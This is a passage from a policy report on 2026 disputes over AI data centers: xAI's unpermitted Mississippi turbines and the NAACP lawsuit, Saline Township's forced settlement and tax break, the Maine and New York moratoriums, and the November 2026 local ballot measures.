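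Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that month that the turbines would not need permits, because each sat on a trailer and would stay for less than 12 months. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that by April 2026 there were at least 27 turbines, able to generate 495 megawatts.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stated in January 2026 that even portable or temporary turbines require permits, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center. Five days later, xAI applied to run 41 turbines in Southaven. Nobody spoke in favor at the public hearing in February. Mississippi approved the permit three weeks later, and local groups have appealed.

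The NAACP sued xAI in April, alleging that the 27 turbines still had no permit. In May it asked the court to shut them down while the case continued. Southaven residents have also filed a proposed class action over noise and home values, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*.

The federal government sided with xAI. The Justice Department asked the court in June to dismiss the NAACP's suit, and the head of the EPA backed the request in July (Kanu and Wittenberg (2026), in *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI*). The government argued that the Constitution leaves enforcement decisions to the executive branch and that the EPA had chosen not to adopt the NAACP's legal theory, according to a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The NAACP replied that the Clean Air Act lets private groups enforce it. The court rejected the government's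 request on October 19. Within days, the Justice Department filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government could end the suit (Moltzen (2026), in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*).

On October 30 Judge Debra Brown also refused xAI's request to dismiss the case. She accepted that Mississippi's regulator had told the company about the exemption, but held that the court did not have to follow the regulator's view. She wrote that the plant is not a mobile source under the federal rules that Mississippi has adopted. The ruling lets the suit continue but does not impose a penalty.

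Fines alone might not deter a company in xAI's position. The NAACP is seeking up to $124,426 a day for each violation. A single violation lasting a year would cost at most $45 million, or about $1.2 billion if the court counted each of the 27 turbines separately. At the typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt estimated by Epoch AI, 495 megawatts would support a data center costing about $22 billion. A company racing its competitors might accept even the larger fine in order to open early, but an order to turn off the turbines would be much harder to cope with.

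### How much the turbines pollute

Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, and fine particles that can damage the heart and lungs. The evidence for Memphis includes some measurements, while most of the figures for Southaven are estimates of what the turbines could emit.

A study using NASA data found that nitrogen dioxide in Memphis rose by 3 percent after xAI arrived, with peaks in late 2024, according to a TIME article that the Southern Environmental Law Center cites. Weather or traffic could explain part of an average increase that small, but the increase close to the site could also have been larger than the average. The City of Memphis commissioned air tests in June 2025 and reported no dangerous levels of the pollutants measured, but the tests were brief and did not cover ozone, the main ingredient of smog. Neither result shows how much xAI's turbines affected people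 living nearby over a full year.

The NAACP estimates that the 27 turbines in Southaven could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* gives a later allegation of more than 5,000 tons, along with 47 tons of formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution* includes a chart in which xAI's turbines emit far more nitrogen oxides than the area's airport, a chemical plant or a large gas power plant. The chart probably overstates the difference, because some of xAI's figures are the maximums set in permits, while those for the other sites come from a 2020 emissions inventory.

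The law center also commissioned a study of fine particles from the 41 turbines in the permit application. Researchers at the firm Empower Analytics projected health damages in the tens of millions of dollars. xAI's main legal defense, that it relied on the state's exemption, has no bearing on whether these estimates are right.

### Saline Township's refusal and the developer's lawsuit

Saline Township is a farming community near Ann Arbor. The developer Related Digital wanted to build a data center on 250 acres of a 575-acre property. On September 10, 2025, the township board voted four to one against rezoning the land. According to Planet Detroit (2025), the board's treasurer said that the project conflicted with the township's master plan and that emergency services were not ready for it. Related Digital and the landowners sued two days after the vote.

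They accused the township of exclusionary zoning. Michigan law generally prevents a local government from completely excluding a legitimate land use with a demonstrated need, unless the community has no suitable location for it. The township had an industrial zoning category that would have allowed a data center, but no land in that category. Related's lawyers called that category "mere window dressing", according to Inside Climate News' *Data Center Developer Takes a Small Michigan Farming Community to Court*.

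The township could have argued that the area did not need the data center or that the farmland was unsuitable. The board settled rather than risk losing, so no court ruled on either argument. Its lawyers had warned that the landowners would add a claim for damages if the board refused to settle. One resident, Tim Bruneau, said the lawyers had scared the board with the example of a $50 million judgment against another Michigan community. A judgment that size would cost Saline Township about $22,000 per resident. The township's attorney, Fred Lucas, called such an outcome "rare" but "not impossible".

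After more than two hours in closed session, the board voted four to one to settle, with the supervisor, James Marion, opposed. Lucas called the settlement "the lesser of two evils".

The township did get some concessions from Related, which agreed to preserve the rest of the property, limit noise to 55 decibels and use no water for cooling. It also promised $14 million, about 0.03 percent of the campus's current value, for farmland preservation, fire services and community projects. Bruneau thought the township should have demanded far more or refused to settle, and worried that saving water would mean using more electricity.

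A neighbor, Kathryn Haushalter, tried to overturn the settlement by arguing that the board had not voted on it in public. The township blamed a clerical error in its records, and a judge refused to let Haushalter join the case (Planet Detroit). Residents who sued over the Digital Gateway had succeeded with a similar procedural argument, but they were challenging a rezoning, while Haushalter was trying to reopen a settlement that a court had already approved.

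Sarah Mills of the University of Michigan, who helps communities plan for energy projects, recommends that other communities protect themselves by choosing suitable industrial land before a developer arrives. Planning early can be politically dangerous, however. In Mason, Michigan, the city council began writing data center rules in 2025, before any developer had applied. Council member Elaine Ferris said the aim was to protect the city, but residents gathered enough signatures to force a vote on recalling her in November 2026. Figueroa Nogueira (2026), in *Residents and officials feeling powerless in Michigan data center fights*, counted at least 28 Michigan officials who had faced recall efforts over data centers. Ferris appeared to be the only one whose recall reached the November ballot.

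### The power contract

The Barn also needed a contract with the local utility, DTE Electric, for 1,383 megawatts. The Michigan Public Service Commission approved it with conditions on December 18, 2025, seven weeks after the companies announced the project. The commission has no authority over where data centers go, so it could consider the effect on other customers but not the township's objections to the site. Michigan Public Service Commission's *MPSC approves DTE Electric energy contracts for data center* (2025) sets out the main terms:

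| Term | Contract for The Barn | DTE's usual terms for large customers |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum length | 19 years | 5 years |
| Minimum payment, as a share of contracted power | 80% | 50–60% |
| Payment for closing early | Up to 10 years of minimum bills | None specified |

If the campus used only half of its contracted power, it would still pay for 80 percent, or about 1,106 megawatts. These terms address the risk that a utility builds plants for a customer that then leaves. The commission also required DTE to absorb any cost of serving the campus that it could not recover from Oracle's subsidiary, and to cut power to the campus before other customers in an emergency.

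The main objection of Michigan's attorney general, Dana Nessel, is that the commission approved the contracts ex parte, meaning that outside parties could not examine the full terms or present evidence in a formal hearing. State law allows this only if other customers' costs will not rise. Nessel argues that DTE's own filings project an increase for at least one group of customers (Michigan Attorney General, *AG Nessel Briefs Appeal Over MPSC Approval of DTE’s Saline Data Center*, 2026).

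According to Davidson (2026), the commission replies that its staff reviewed the unredacted contracts and that other customers will save $300 million a year. Environmental groups say the deal exposes those customers to nearly $500 million in upfront costs. Both claims could be true if customers help finance the work first and benefit later. But outsiders cannot check the savings because much of the contract is secret, as with OpenAI's contract in Savannah.

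Nessel took the case to the Michigan Court of Appeals in April 2026, the same month the developers said they had secured financing and begun major construction. If the court orders a new hearing, the commission may have to reconsider a contract for a campus that is nearly finished. Rejecting the contract then would be much harder than in 2025.

### Why the township could not limit the tax break

The settlement also required the township to support a 12-year, 50 percent property tax reduction, which the parties had agreed to when they valued the project at $4.8 billion. By July 2026 Oracle valued the project at $43 billion, which raised the tax break to $147 million a year. On July 14 the board voted to apply the reduction only to the original $4.8 billion, cutting the tax break to less than $20 million (Gardner 2026, *Massive data center wins local tax break*).

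Three days later the board unanimously reversed itself. Planet Detroit (2026) reported that the board's lawyer had advised that the cap would violate the settlement and expose the township to damages and legal costs. Oracle says the project will still generate an average of more than $150 million a year in taxes.

Tom Hammond had replaced Marion as Saline Township's supervisor by the time of the tax vote, but the settlement bound the new board as well as the old one. A court-approved settlement therefore gives a developer some protection against future elections. In Prince William County, by contrast, voters elected a board that refused to approve the Digital Gateway again.

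In August 2026 Haushalter asked the State Tax Commission to reject the tax break. The township had planned a required hearing on it for September 10, 2025, the night the board refused the rezoning. According to Michigan Advance's *In bid to stop Saline Data Center tax break* (2026), the township's attorney told the board it no longer needed the hearing because it had just rejected the project. Haushalter's lawyer argues it is now too late to hold one because construction started more than six months ago. Losing the tax break would cost Oracle about 0.3 percent of the project's value each year, so it is unlikely to stop construction.

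### What the opponents asked for

None of the main demands in either place concerned AI models. The NAACP wants pollution controls, penalties and an order to shut down the turbines. In Saline Township, residents and officials raised concerns at public meetings about traffic, noise, water and energy. "We're a farming rural township, and that's what we want to stay", Marion told Inside Climate News. At a meeting about the tax break, one resident told the company, "We don't want you, we don't want your money", according to WXYZ. Someone who wants the campus gone would probably not accept it in return for a promise about AI safety.

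The laws they used also gave them little reason to make demands about models. A court hearing a Clean Air Act case can order a company to control its pollution, and zoning conditions generally have to concern how land is used and the effects of that use. Related could have volunteered other commitments in the settlement, but Saline Township was in a weak position to ask for them.

The dispute in Saline Township has not visibly slowed the project. In October 2025 the developer hoped to open the campus as early as 2027, and in August 2026 completion was still planned for 2027. Opponents in Southaven have a better chance of affecting a frontier AI company, because a judge could order xAI to turn off 495 megawatts of generation. But xAI could respond by installing pollution controls or by using the turbines covered by its Mississippi permit, if that permit survives the appeal. The neighbors would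 then have cleaner air, and xAI could keep training its models.

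## Statewide pauses: Maine's veto and New York's order

In 2026 two state legislatures voted to pause permits for large data centers. Governor Janet Mills vetoed Maine's bill in April because it made no exception for a project at a closed paper mill. New York's legislature passed its bill in June. Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it, but in July she ordered a narrower pause, the first statewide moratorium on data centers in the country.

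A statewide pause is harder for a developer to get around than a local refusal. Related Digital could sue Saline Township, and Beale could go ahead under Pima County's authority after Tucson turned it down. A developer that cannot get a state permit has to wait, leave the state, or, if possible, redesign the project so that it no longer needs the permit.

### Maine's bill and the mill in Jay

Maine's bill, LD 307, would have barred state and local agencies from accepting applications for new data centers of 20 megawatts or more until November 1, 2027, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers* (2026). It would also have set up a state council to study the economic opportunities of data centers and their risks to ratepayers, the grid and the environment (Ryan, *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium*, 2026).

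The legislature passed the bill in mid-April. Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) reported that nearly all Democrats supported the bill but that its backers fell well short of two-thirds, which suggests that few Republicans joined them. *Governor Mills vetoes bill to pause large-scale AI data center development* (2026), a statement by the environmental group Maine Conservation Voters, nevertheless called the vote bipartisan.

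Mills, a Democrat then running for the US Senate, vetoed the bill on April 24. She called a moratorium "appropriate" in her letter to lawmakers, but said in *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307* that she would have signed the bill if it had exempted a $550 million data center planned for the former Androscoggin Mill in Jay. The mill made up about 22 percent of the town's tax base when it closed in 2023. Mills expected the project to create more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones. The developers planned to reuse the mill's buildings, water supply and electrical equipment, which Mills said would avoid the harms that worried the bill's supporters.

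Jay wanted the data center and the state would have stopped it, the opposite of Saline Township's position. The town, the county commissioners and the regional chamber of commerce had written to Mills in support. Local consent is a good answer to complaints about noise or land, but a weaker one to complaints about electricity bills, which can rise well beyond the host town. Reusing the mill's grid connection might save on power lines, but someone would still have to generate the electricity.

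In *With Veto of AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026), the national environmental group Food & Water Watch urged legislators to override the veto. An override required two-thirds support, which the bill had never had, and the veto stood. Mills said she would create the study council by executive order. She also signed a separate bill, LD 713, that excludes data centers from the state's business tax incentive programs.

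### The bill New York's legislature passed

In February 2026, New York legislators proposed a pause of at least three years, making New York the sixth state with a moratorium proposal, according to PYMNTS's *New York Becomes Sixth State to Propose Moratorium on Data Center Construction* (2026). By June they had cut the pause to one year. The Assembly passed the new bill 102 to 39 on June 4, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*, and the Senate passed it by a similar ratio. The bill's Senate number is S10642, though some documents give it as S.10462.

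The New York State Senate's *Responsible Data Center Development Act* (2026) would temporarily stop the state's Department of Environmental Conservation from issuing new approvals to data centers with a peak demand of 20 megawatts or more. Permit renewals and projects already under construction would be exempt. The department would have 18 months to report on data centers' use of electricity, water and land, and on their pollution, electronic waste and public subsidies. The pause would end six months before the report was due, so the department could start issuing permits again before lawmakers had its recommendations.

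The bill's permanent rules might matter more than its pause. Utilities would have to put large data centers in a separate customer class that pays the full cost of serving them. Data centers would also have to cover any rise in energy prices they caused for everyone else. Households in the PJM region have no such protection from higher capacity prices. The rule on price increases would be difficult to apply, because regulators would have to decide how much of each increase was due to data centers.

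Data centers of 5 megawatts or more would need to get a third of their electricity from renewable sources starting in 2030, and 90 percent starting in 2040. New sites of 20 megawatts or more would pay for improvements in the host community, such as heat pumps, solar panels or drinking water infrastructure.

The bill also required builders to pay prevailing wages, the rates that apply on public works, or to use a union labor agreement. But hours after legislative leaders said the bill would pass, several major building unions began a campaign to defeat it or lay the groundwork for a veto, Newsday reported.

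### Hochul's executive order

Hochul had earlier said municipalities should decide whether to accept data centers. On July 14 she signed Executive Order 62. One of her staff told reporters that the legislature's bill was "complicated" and that an order was the fastest way to act, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order*.

New York's environmental department must pause applications for discretionary permits to build or expand data centers of 50 megawatts or more, according to a summary of the order by the law firm DLA Piper, *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). A permit is discretionary when officials can use their judgment to decide whether to grant it and on what conditions. Applications that the department had declared complete before July 14 can proceed.

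| | Maine's LD 307 | New York's bill | New York's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest data center covered | 20 megawatts | 20 megawatts | 50 megawatts |
| What stops | State and local applications | New approvals from the state environmental department | The same department's discretionary permits |
| When the pause ends | November 1, 2027 | One year after the law takes effect | When the state finishes its impact statement |
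| Status | Vetoed April 24, 2026 | Awaiting the governor's decision in September 2026 | In force since July 14, 2026 |

The higher threshold probably makes little difference to frontier AI. According to the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026), an announcement from the bill's sponsor, 28 large data centers were waiting to connect to the state's grid and would need 9,682 megawatts in total, an average of about 346 each. The threshold matters more to people living near smaller sites. Assemblymember Anna Kelles argues that data centers below 50 megawatts can still have significant economic and environmental effects (Kelles, in *Data Center Moratorium Executive Order Response*).

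The pause lasts until the Department of Public Service, which oversees utilities, completes a generic environmental impact statement. A generic statement examines a whole type of development rather than one project, so it can consider how dozens of data centers would affect the same grid or water supply. This one must cover energy demand, water use and quality, air quality, noise and effects on disadvantaged communities. The department must take public comments and hold a hearing before it publishes the final version.

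Hochul has said this will take up to a year. But the order sets no deadline, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026), so the pause could outlast the one in the legislature's bill. It could also end sooner, because a governor can withdraw an executive order without a vote. If Hochul signed the bill in December 2026, the bill's pause would last until December 2027, five months beyond her estimate for the order.

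### Which projects the order stops

New York had four hyperscale data centers operating and 39 more with pending applications, according to Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation*. The four can keep running. Some of the 39 may also avoid the pause, because their applications were complete in time or because they don't need a discretionary permit from the environmental department. Towns can still approve zoning and building permits, so developers can get local approvals during the pause.

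The best-known project that the order could affect is a $19.4 billion, 500-megawatt data center that Stream Data Centers wants to build at STAMP, an industrial park in Genesee County close to the Tonawanda Seneca Nation. The day before Hochul's order, more than 30 state legislators and several community groups asked the environmental department to withhold permits until it had met environmental and cultural review requirements (King (2026), in *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY*). Hochul's staff said they expected the order to affect the project if it still needed discretionary permits.

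Plug Power, a hydrogen company that owns land at the park, said its $142 million sale to Stream, the developer, would go ahead, with a final deadline in March (Ashley (2026), in *Plug Power announces land sale to Stream Data Centers*). Stream was still pursuing the project in early December, according to Compute Forecast's *New York Banned Data Centers—Except This Massive Project*. Whether the project is exempt, as that headline implies, depends on which state permits it still needs and whether those applications were complete by July 14.

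Even a complete halt in New York would affect only a small part of the national market. New York and New Jersey together had 657 megawatts of data centers operating at the end of 2025, compared with 11,275 in Virginia. But proposals in New York were growing quickly. Nearly 12 gigawatts of data center projects were waiting to connect to the state's grid by May 2026, according to the order, and developers had added more than 8 gigawatts of that in 2025. Many of those projects might never have been built even without the order.

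### Reactions and progress by December

Mark McManus, president of the United Association, a plumbers' and pipefitters' union, told Inside Climate News that the moratorium "kills good-paying union jobs". The pause delays construction work, and New York would lose that work permanently if developers moved their projects to other states. CenterState CEO, an upstate business group, made a more moderate objection in *NY Doesn't Need a Moratorium to Say No to Data Centers*, arguing that the state needed clear, enforceable standards rather than a prohibition. Hochul also says she wants standards, so she and the group disagree mainly about whether to stop issuing permits while the state writes the standards.

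Environmental groups mostly welcomed the order but wanted more. Eric Wood of the New York Public Interest Research Group called it "halfway between the billion-dollar tech industry and her constituents". Food & Water Watch, which had originally proposed a three-year pause, hoped Hochul would extend hers. The town board of East Fishkill, where a proposed data center would need a gigawatt of power, adopted its own three-year moratorium.

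Hochul also ordered the state's economic development agency to write a framework to help towns negotiate benefits with developers. The watchdog group Reinvent Albany wants money from these deals to go toward reducing harm to the whole community, not "goodies to buy off individual residents" (*Recommendations for ESD's Community Investment Framework for Governor's Data Center Moratorium*, 2026).

New York's utility regulator was still working in October on a requirement for data centers to supply their own power or pay a premium for electricity from the grid, according to *Hochul highlights data center permit pause, plans to protect utility customers* (2026). It had announced no rates or starting date. In a related case on grid connections, the regulator's staff are due to publish their proposals on February 12, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York State Public Service Commission Initiates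 New Proceeding*.

The legislature's bill was still awaiting Hochul's decision on September 2 (Hughes 2026, *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*). The law firm Hodgson Russ expected her to veto it by the end of the year (*Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S.*).

Hochul also wants to repeal New York's sales-tax exemption for very large data centers, which requires the legislature's approval. In October the repeal was still a proposal. Arizona took a smaller step in June, when Governor Katie Hobbs, a Democrat, signed a three-year moratorium on new sales-tax breaks for data centers.

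### AI safety and the RAISE Act

New York's bill does not mention artificial intelligence. It has no statement of purpose, but the topics it requires the impact report to cover are all physical or financial. Its sponsor, Senator Kristen Gonzalez, chairs the Senate's technology committee. She complained that large technology companies had been "writing their own rules", but the harms she named were higher energy bills, pollution and the loss of natural resources.

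Hochul gave similar reasons for New York's order, citing utility bills, the grid, land, noise and water. MeriTalk's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year* names AI as one source of the demand for data centers, but DLA Piper's list of topics for the impact statement does not include what AI models can do. The order also exempts Empire AI, the state's own AI research consortium, which fits a concern about the burden of large commercial sites better than a concern about AI computing itself.

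New York regulates frontier AI through a separate law, the RAISE Act, which Hochul signed in 2025. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish safety plans and report critical safety incidents. On the same day as the data center pause, Hochul announced the office that will begin to implement the law. The timing may have been partly coincidental, since she had already proposed the office in January, The National Law Review reported.

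The bill does not make data center permits depend on compliance with the RAISE Act, and published accounts of the order include no such condition. The RAISE Act covers developers even if they train their models in another state, while the pause applies to buildings in New York, whether or not their tenants work on frontier AI. Lawmakers could try to link the two by requiring safety commitments in return for permits, but New York's share of the market is so small that companies could build elsewhere without great expense.

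Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez has taken part in both debates. She has co-sponsored a federal bill to halt AI data centers until national safeguards exist, and she joined Hochul at an October event to promote the pause. That event focused on farmland, water and electricity costs.

### Where the next pauses may come

By September 2026, legislators in at least 15 states, including Georgia and South Carolina, had proposed moratoriums, though few of the bills were likely to become law soon, according to Heatmap's *These 5 States Are Primed for a Data Center Pause* (2026). A Gallup poll published in May found that nearly three-quarters of Americans and more than 60 percent of Republicans opposed data center construction in their area.

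Texas has already moved toward a pause under a Republican governor. On August 3, Greg Abbott told the state's utility regulator and grid operator to audit every data center seeking a grid connection before letting any more proceed (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit*, 2026). Developers must disclose their owners, tax breaks, power and water use, and efforts to limit harm to nearby communities. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that it was unclear how long the audit would take.

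Heatmap counts Texas's pause on approvals as a statewide block, while Jones Day's *Texas Pauses Data Center Approvals for Statewide Audit, Stops Short of Ban* (2026) distinguishes it from a ban. A project that passes the audit can still connect. But a long audit could affect AI companies more than New York's order does, because Texas has been attracting investment that might once have gone to Northern Virginia.

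Heatmap considered New Hampshire the most likely state to act next. The state's Republican governor, Kelly Ayotte, who was running for re-election, said in August that putting a data center there made no sense. She planned to include a moratorium in her 2027 budget proposal. The state has almost no data centers, so a pause would cost the industry little.

Heatmap rated Arizona's chances of a statewide pause as medium to high after its Democratic attorney general, Kris Mayes, called for one over water cuts and strain on the grid. Mayes cannot impose a pause herself. The other states on Heatmap's list are Kansas, Ohio and Oklahoma. Of the states on the list, Arizona and Ohio would matter most to AI developers, because Phoenix and Columbus are each larger data center markets than New York and New Jersey combined.

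## The local ballot measures of 2026

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures about data centers, and opponents won 40 of them. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than 1,000 people near Fargo. In most earlier disputes, residents had to persuade a board, a judge or a regulator, but a binding ballot measure lets them decide for themselves. Nine of the 41 measures were only advisory.

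### What each count includes

The count of 40 out of 41 comes from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics. On that site, *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) explains that voters approved 27 measures that limited data centers or expressed opposition to them, and defeated 13 that would have favored them. Voters had also decided six local measures earlier in the year, all in favor of limits. Adding those six gives 46 out of 47, which *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) reports as the total for the year up to November 13.

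*Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, Newsweek, 2026) mistakenly gives 46 of 47 as the result of the November election. It also describes all 46 as restrictions that voters passed, when at least 13 were pro-data-center proposals that voters rejected. Senator Sanders has used the results to press Congress to act on AI.

*Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), a tracker run by the polling firm Redbud Consulting, gives a slightly higher count. Its total for November 3 was 45, again with Harwood as the only exception, according to *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’* (Rogelberg, 2026). The total is probably higher because the tracker started with Ballotpedia's list and added measures from county election offices, local news and another tracker. Stories from election night give lower numbers because some towns were still counting. *Voters across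 the country reject data centers* (Whalen, 2026) reported 33 restrictions passed or ahead and about a dozen measures with no results yet.

All these totals count measures, and some disputes produced more than one. Four of the 41, for example, were rezonings for a single $6 billion data center in Wilmington, Ohio.

### What the measures do

The table follows Bonatesta's breakdown of the November 3 results.

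| Measure | Number | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida | Approved |
| Partial ban | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine | Approved |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine | Approved |
| New zoning rules | 2 | Ohio | Approved |
| Voter approval for large projects | 2 | Ohio, Wisconsin | Approved |
| Financial guarantees from developers | 1 | Ohio | Approved |
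| Advisory question opposing data centers | 2 | Illinois | Approved |
| Advisory question supporting data centers | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio | Rejected |
| Permission to build on particular land | 5 | Ohio (4), Nevada | Rejected |
| Terms for negotiating with a developer | 1 | Ohio | Rejected |
| Extra review of large projects | 1 | North Dakota | Rejected |

Voters decided against data centers on 40 measures. This took a yes vote on 27 of them and a no vote on 13, so voters were not simply rejecting whatever was on the ballot.

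Most of the partial bans are in Ohio, and several limit power use. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). This limit still allows a small data center for a bank or hospital, but it rules out the largest AI sites, such as Amazon's New Carlisle campus, where the computing equipment draws more than 40 times as much power. Trapnell lists five Ohio towns with outright bans, while Bonatesta counts three, probably because Bonatesta treats a ban with narrow exceptions as partial.

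In a referendum, voters uphold or overturn a decision that local officials have already made. Wilmington had rezoned four parcels from residential to industrial use. Residents petitioned for a vote on each rezoning, and voters overturned all four. Unlike the opponents of the Digital Gateway, who had to find a legal error to undo a rezoning, Wilmington's opponents needed only a majority of the vote.

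Grove City, Ohio, now requires voter approval for any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day. Project Blue's original first phase would have stayed under the water limit, at 393,000 gallons a day, but its 290 acres and 286 megawatts would each have triggered a vote. Janesville, Wisconsin, adopted a similar rule for projects costing more than $450 million at one site. Rules like these may give residents more leverage than a ban would, because developers have a reason to offer them something in return for approval.

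The remaining Ohio measures are narrower. Two in Adams County created zoning rules for unincorporated areas, so a developer there will need land zoned for a compatible use. Perry will require financial guarantees from hyperscale developers that want certain tax incentives. In Ashville, voters threw out a document that set terms for the village's negotiations with the data center company EdgeConneX.

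All seven Illinois measures were advisory, so local officials can ignore them. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, therefore overstates the results by describing every vote outside Harwood as a ban or a halt to all planned facilities. The other 32 measures concerned binding rules or decisions, but a town's rules apply only within its boundary. A developer may be able to build just outside it, much as Beale went ahead in Pima County without Tucson.

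None of the kinds of measure in the table sets conditions on AI models or the companies that train them.

### Who put them on the ballot

Citizens placed more than half of the measures on the ballot by petition, according to Mahoney, and local governments placed the rest. In Boulder City, Nevada, officials asked voters to allow data centers on one area of land, and voters refused.

Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures, partly because Conserve Ohio, a campaign against data center development, helped local leaders in many of the towns draft ballot language. A separate campaign had tried to ban data centers above 25 megawatts statewide, the same limit that several towns later adopted. It needed 413,487 valid signatures by July 1, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*, and its proposal was not on the November ballot.

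A local petition needs far fewer signatures, though the number varies widely. Wilmington's required 1,122, while one in Frederick County, Maryland, required 15,611. In Joplin, Missouri, opponents collected about 2,800 of the roughly 5,000 signatures they needed. The town clerk in Marana, Arizona, rejected about 2,800 signatures from opponents because the petitions left out the legal descriptions of the land. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that residents could not force a vote on a data center's tax incentives.

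### Harwood's exception

The measure in Harwood came out of a dispute over Polaris Forge 2, a 280-megawatt data center that the developer Applied Digital is building for Oracle to use. The mayors of Harwood and Fargo signed nondisclosure agreements with the company in July 2025. Residents learned of the project in August, and the city council approved it in September. Michael Swartz, a software developer who worried about noise near an elementary school, helped form Voices of Harwood, a group that drafted an amendment to the city's charter.

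The amendment would have applied to large industrial projects in general. *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that before approving one, the city would have needed an independent review of the technical information, at least one public hearing and written findings backed by "substantial" evidence. The amendment would not have banned anything or affected the data center already under construction. Voters rejected it by 325 to 105 (76 percent to 24 percent).

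Mayor Blake Hankey opposed the amendment, saying it would have affected other businesses and been too expensive for a small city to administer. The regional chamber of commerce and a group of residents paid for mailers against it, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026). Swartz complained that the ballot summary had been rewritten to make the proposal sound more burdensome. He said he would probably have voted no himself if he had read only the summary.

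News stories that described Harwood as voting for data centers overstated the result, since someone could dislike data centers and still agree with Hankey about the cost of the reviews. But the defeat is a setback for opponents. Harwood's residents had lived through the planning and construction of a large data center nearby, and three-quarters of those who voted rejected even a modest check on the next one.

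### Other votes in 2026

Harwood was the year's only exception until December 1, when voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, approved up to $55 billion in industrial revenue bonds for a data center that the company Serverfarm is already building (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). The city council had authorized the bonds in July, and opponents then collected 425 signatures on each of two petitions to force a vote. McCauley notes that residents were voting on the financing, not directly on whether the data center could be built. The two Clarksville measures bring the year's total to 46 out of 49.

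Two more votes were due in December. Hollis, Maine, was to vote on December 8 on a 180-day moratorium covering data centers as small as 2,500 square feet. Town officials had lowered that threshold from 25,000 square feet the day after the November election. Mandan, North Dakota, was to vote a week after Hollis on banning data centers of 25 megawatts or more, in response to a proposal by the developer Stark Power.

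The six votes before November included Port Washington's referendum on large subsidies. In the spring of 2026, voters in a small Missouri town also removed half of their city council for failing to protect residents from the effects of a data center, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local political revolts threaten to derail US data center projects*. Opponents were trying to remove the other half and the mayor. Michigan had similar recall efforts, including one in Mason.

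Removing a council member is a less precise remedy than a referendum, because the new council may oppose the next project but be unable to cancel one that its predecessor approved, as Saline Township found with its settlement. Some pressure on officials has been criminal. Tom's Hardware reports that an Indianapolis council member who voted for a data center received a threatening note and found bullet holes in his home.

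### Would other towns vote the same way?

A town votes on data centers only if someone puts the question on its ballot, which usually means that opponents have already organized. In Wilmington, for example, opponents needed 1,122 signatures, or 35 percent of the votes cast in the last election for governor, which implies that about 3,200 people had voted. They submitted 1,529, nearly half that number, so at that turnout they had most of the votes they needed before the campaign began. Towns whose residents welcome a data center, or have never heard of one nearby, seldom hold such a vote.

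The sample also leaves out some places where opposition was strong enough to win without an election. In Mason, Michigan, residents submitted 700 signatures against a data center ordinance they considered too weak. The city council repealed it 4–2 in March 2026, so the referendum never took place. Tucson's council rejected Project Blue without a ballot measure, and in July 2026 Prince William County's new board turned down a plan covering nearly 2,000 acres. The 41 results therefore cannot show what an average town would do.

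National polls are better evidence on that point because they do not depend on who organized a petition. Gallup found that 70 percent of Americans oppose an AI data center in their area, according to Giella, who also reports that nearly half are "strongly" opposed but does not make clear whether that means half of opponents or half of everyone polled. A UMass Amherst poll found that only 11 percent would support one in their area. An October poll by Bowling Green State University found that 71 percent of respondents in Ohio favored a temporary ban on new construction. Opinion may also have changed quickly. In Virginia, support for data centers fell from 69 percent of voters in 2023 to 35 percent, Tom's Hardware reports.

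The polls make the near-unanimous results less surprising. Mahoney reports that 77 percent of voters across the November measures sided against data centers, not far above Gallup's 70 percent. If opinion were about 70 to 30 in nearly every town, opponents would win nearly every vote despite a large minority against them. The comparison is rough because the 77 percent combines votes on outright bans with votes on much milder measures, but it suggests that the results do not depend entirely on where opponents had organized.

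But people answering a poll usually have no particular project in mind. A real proposal comes with promises of tax revenue and jobs, and local officials may campaign for it. The votes in Harwood and Clarksville suggest that majorities can side with a developer under those conditions, at least once construction has started. In Port Washington, however, voters restricted subsidies while construction was under way.

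### Why people object

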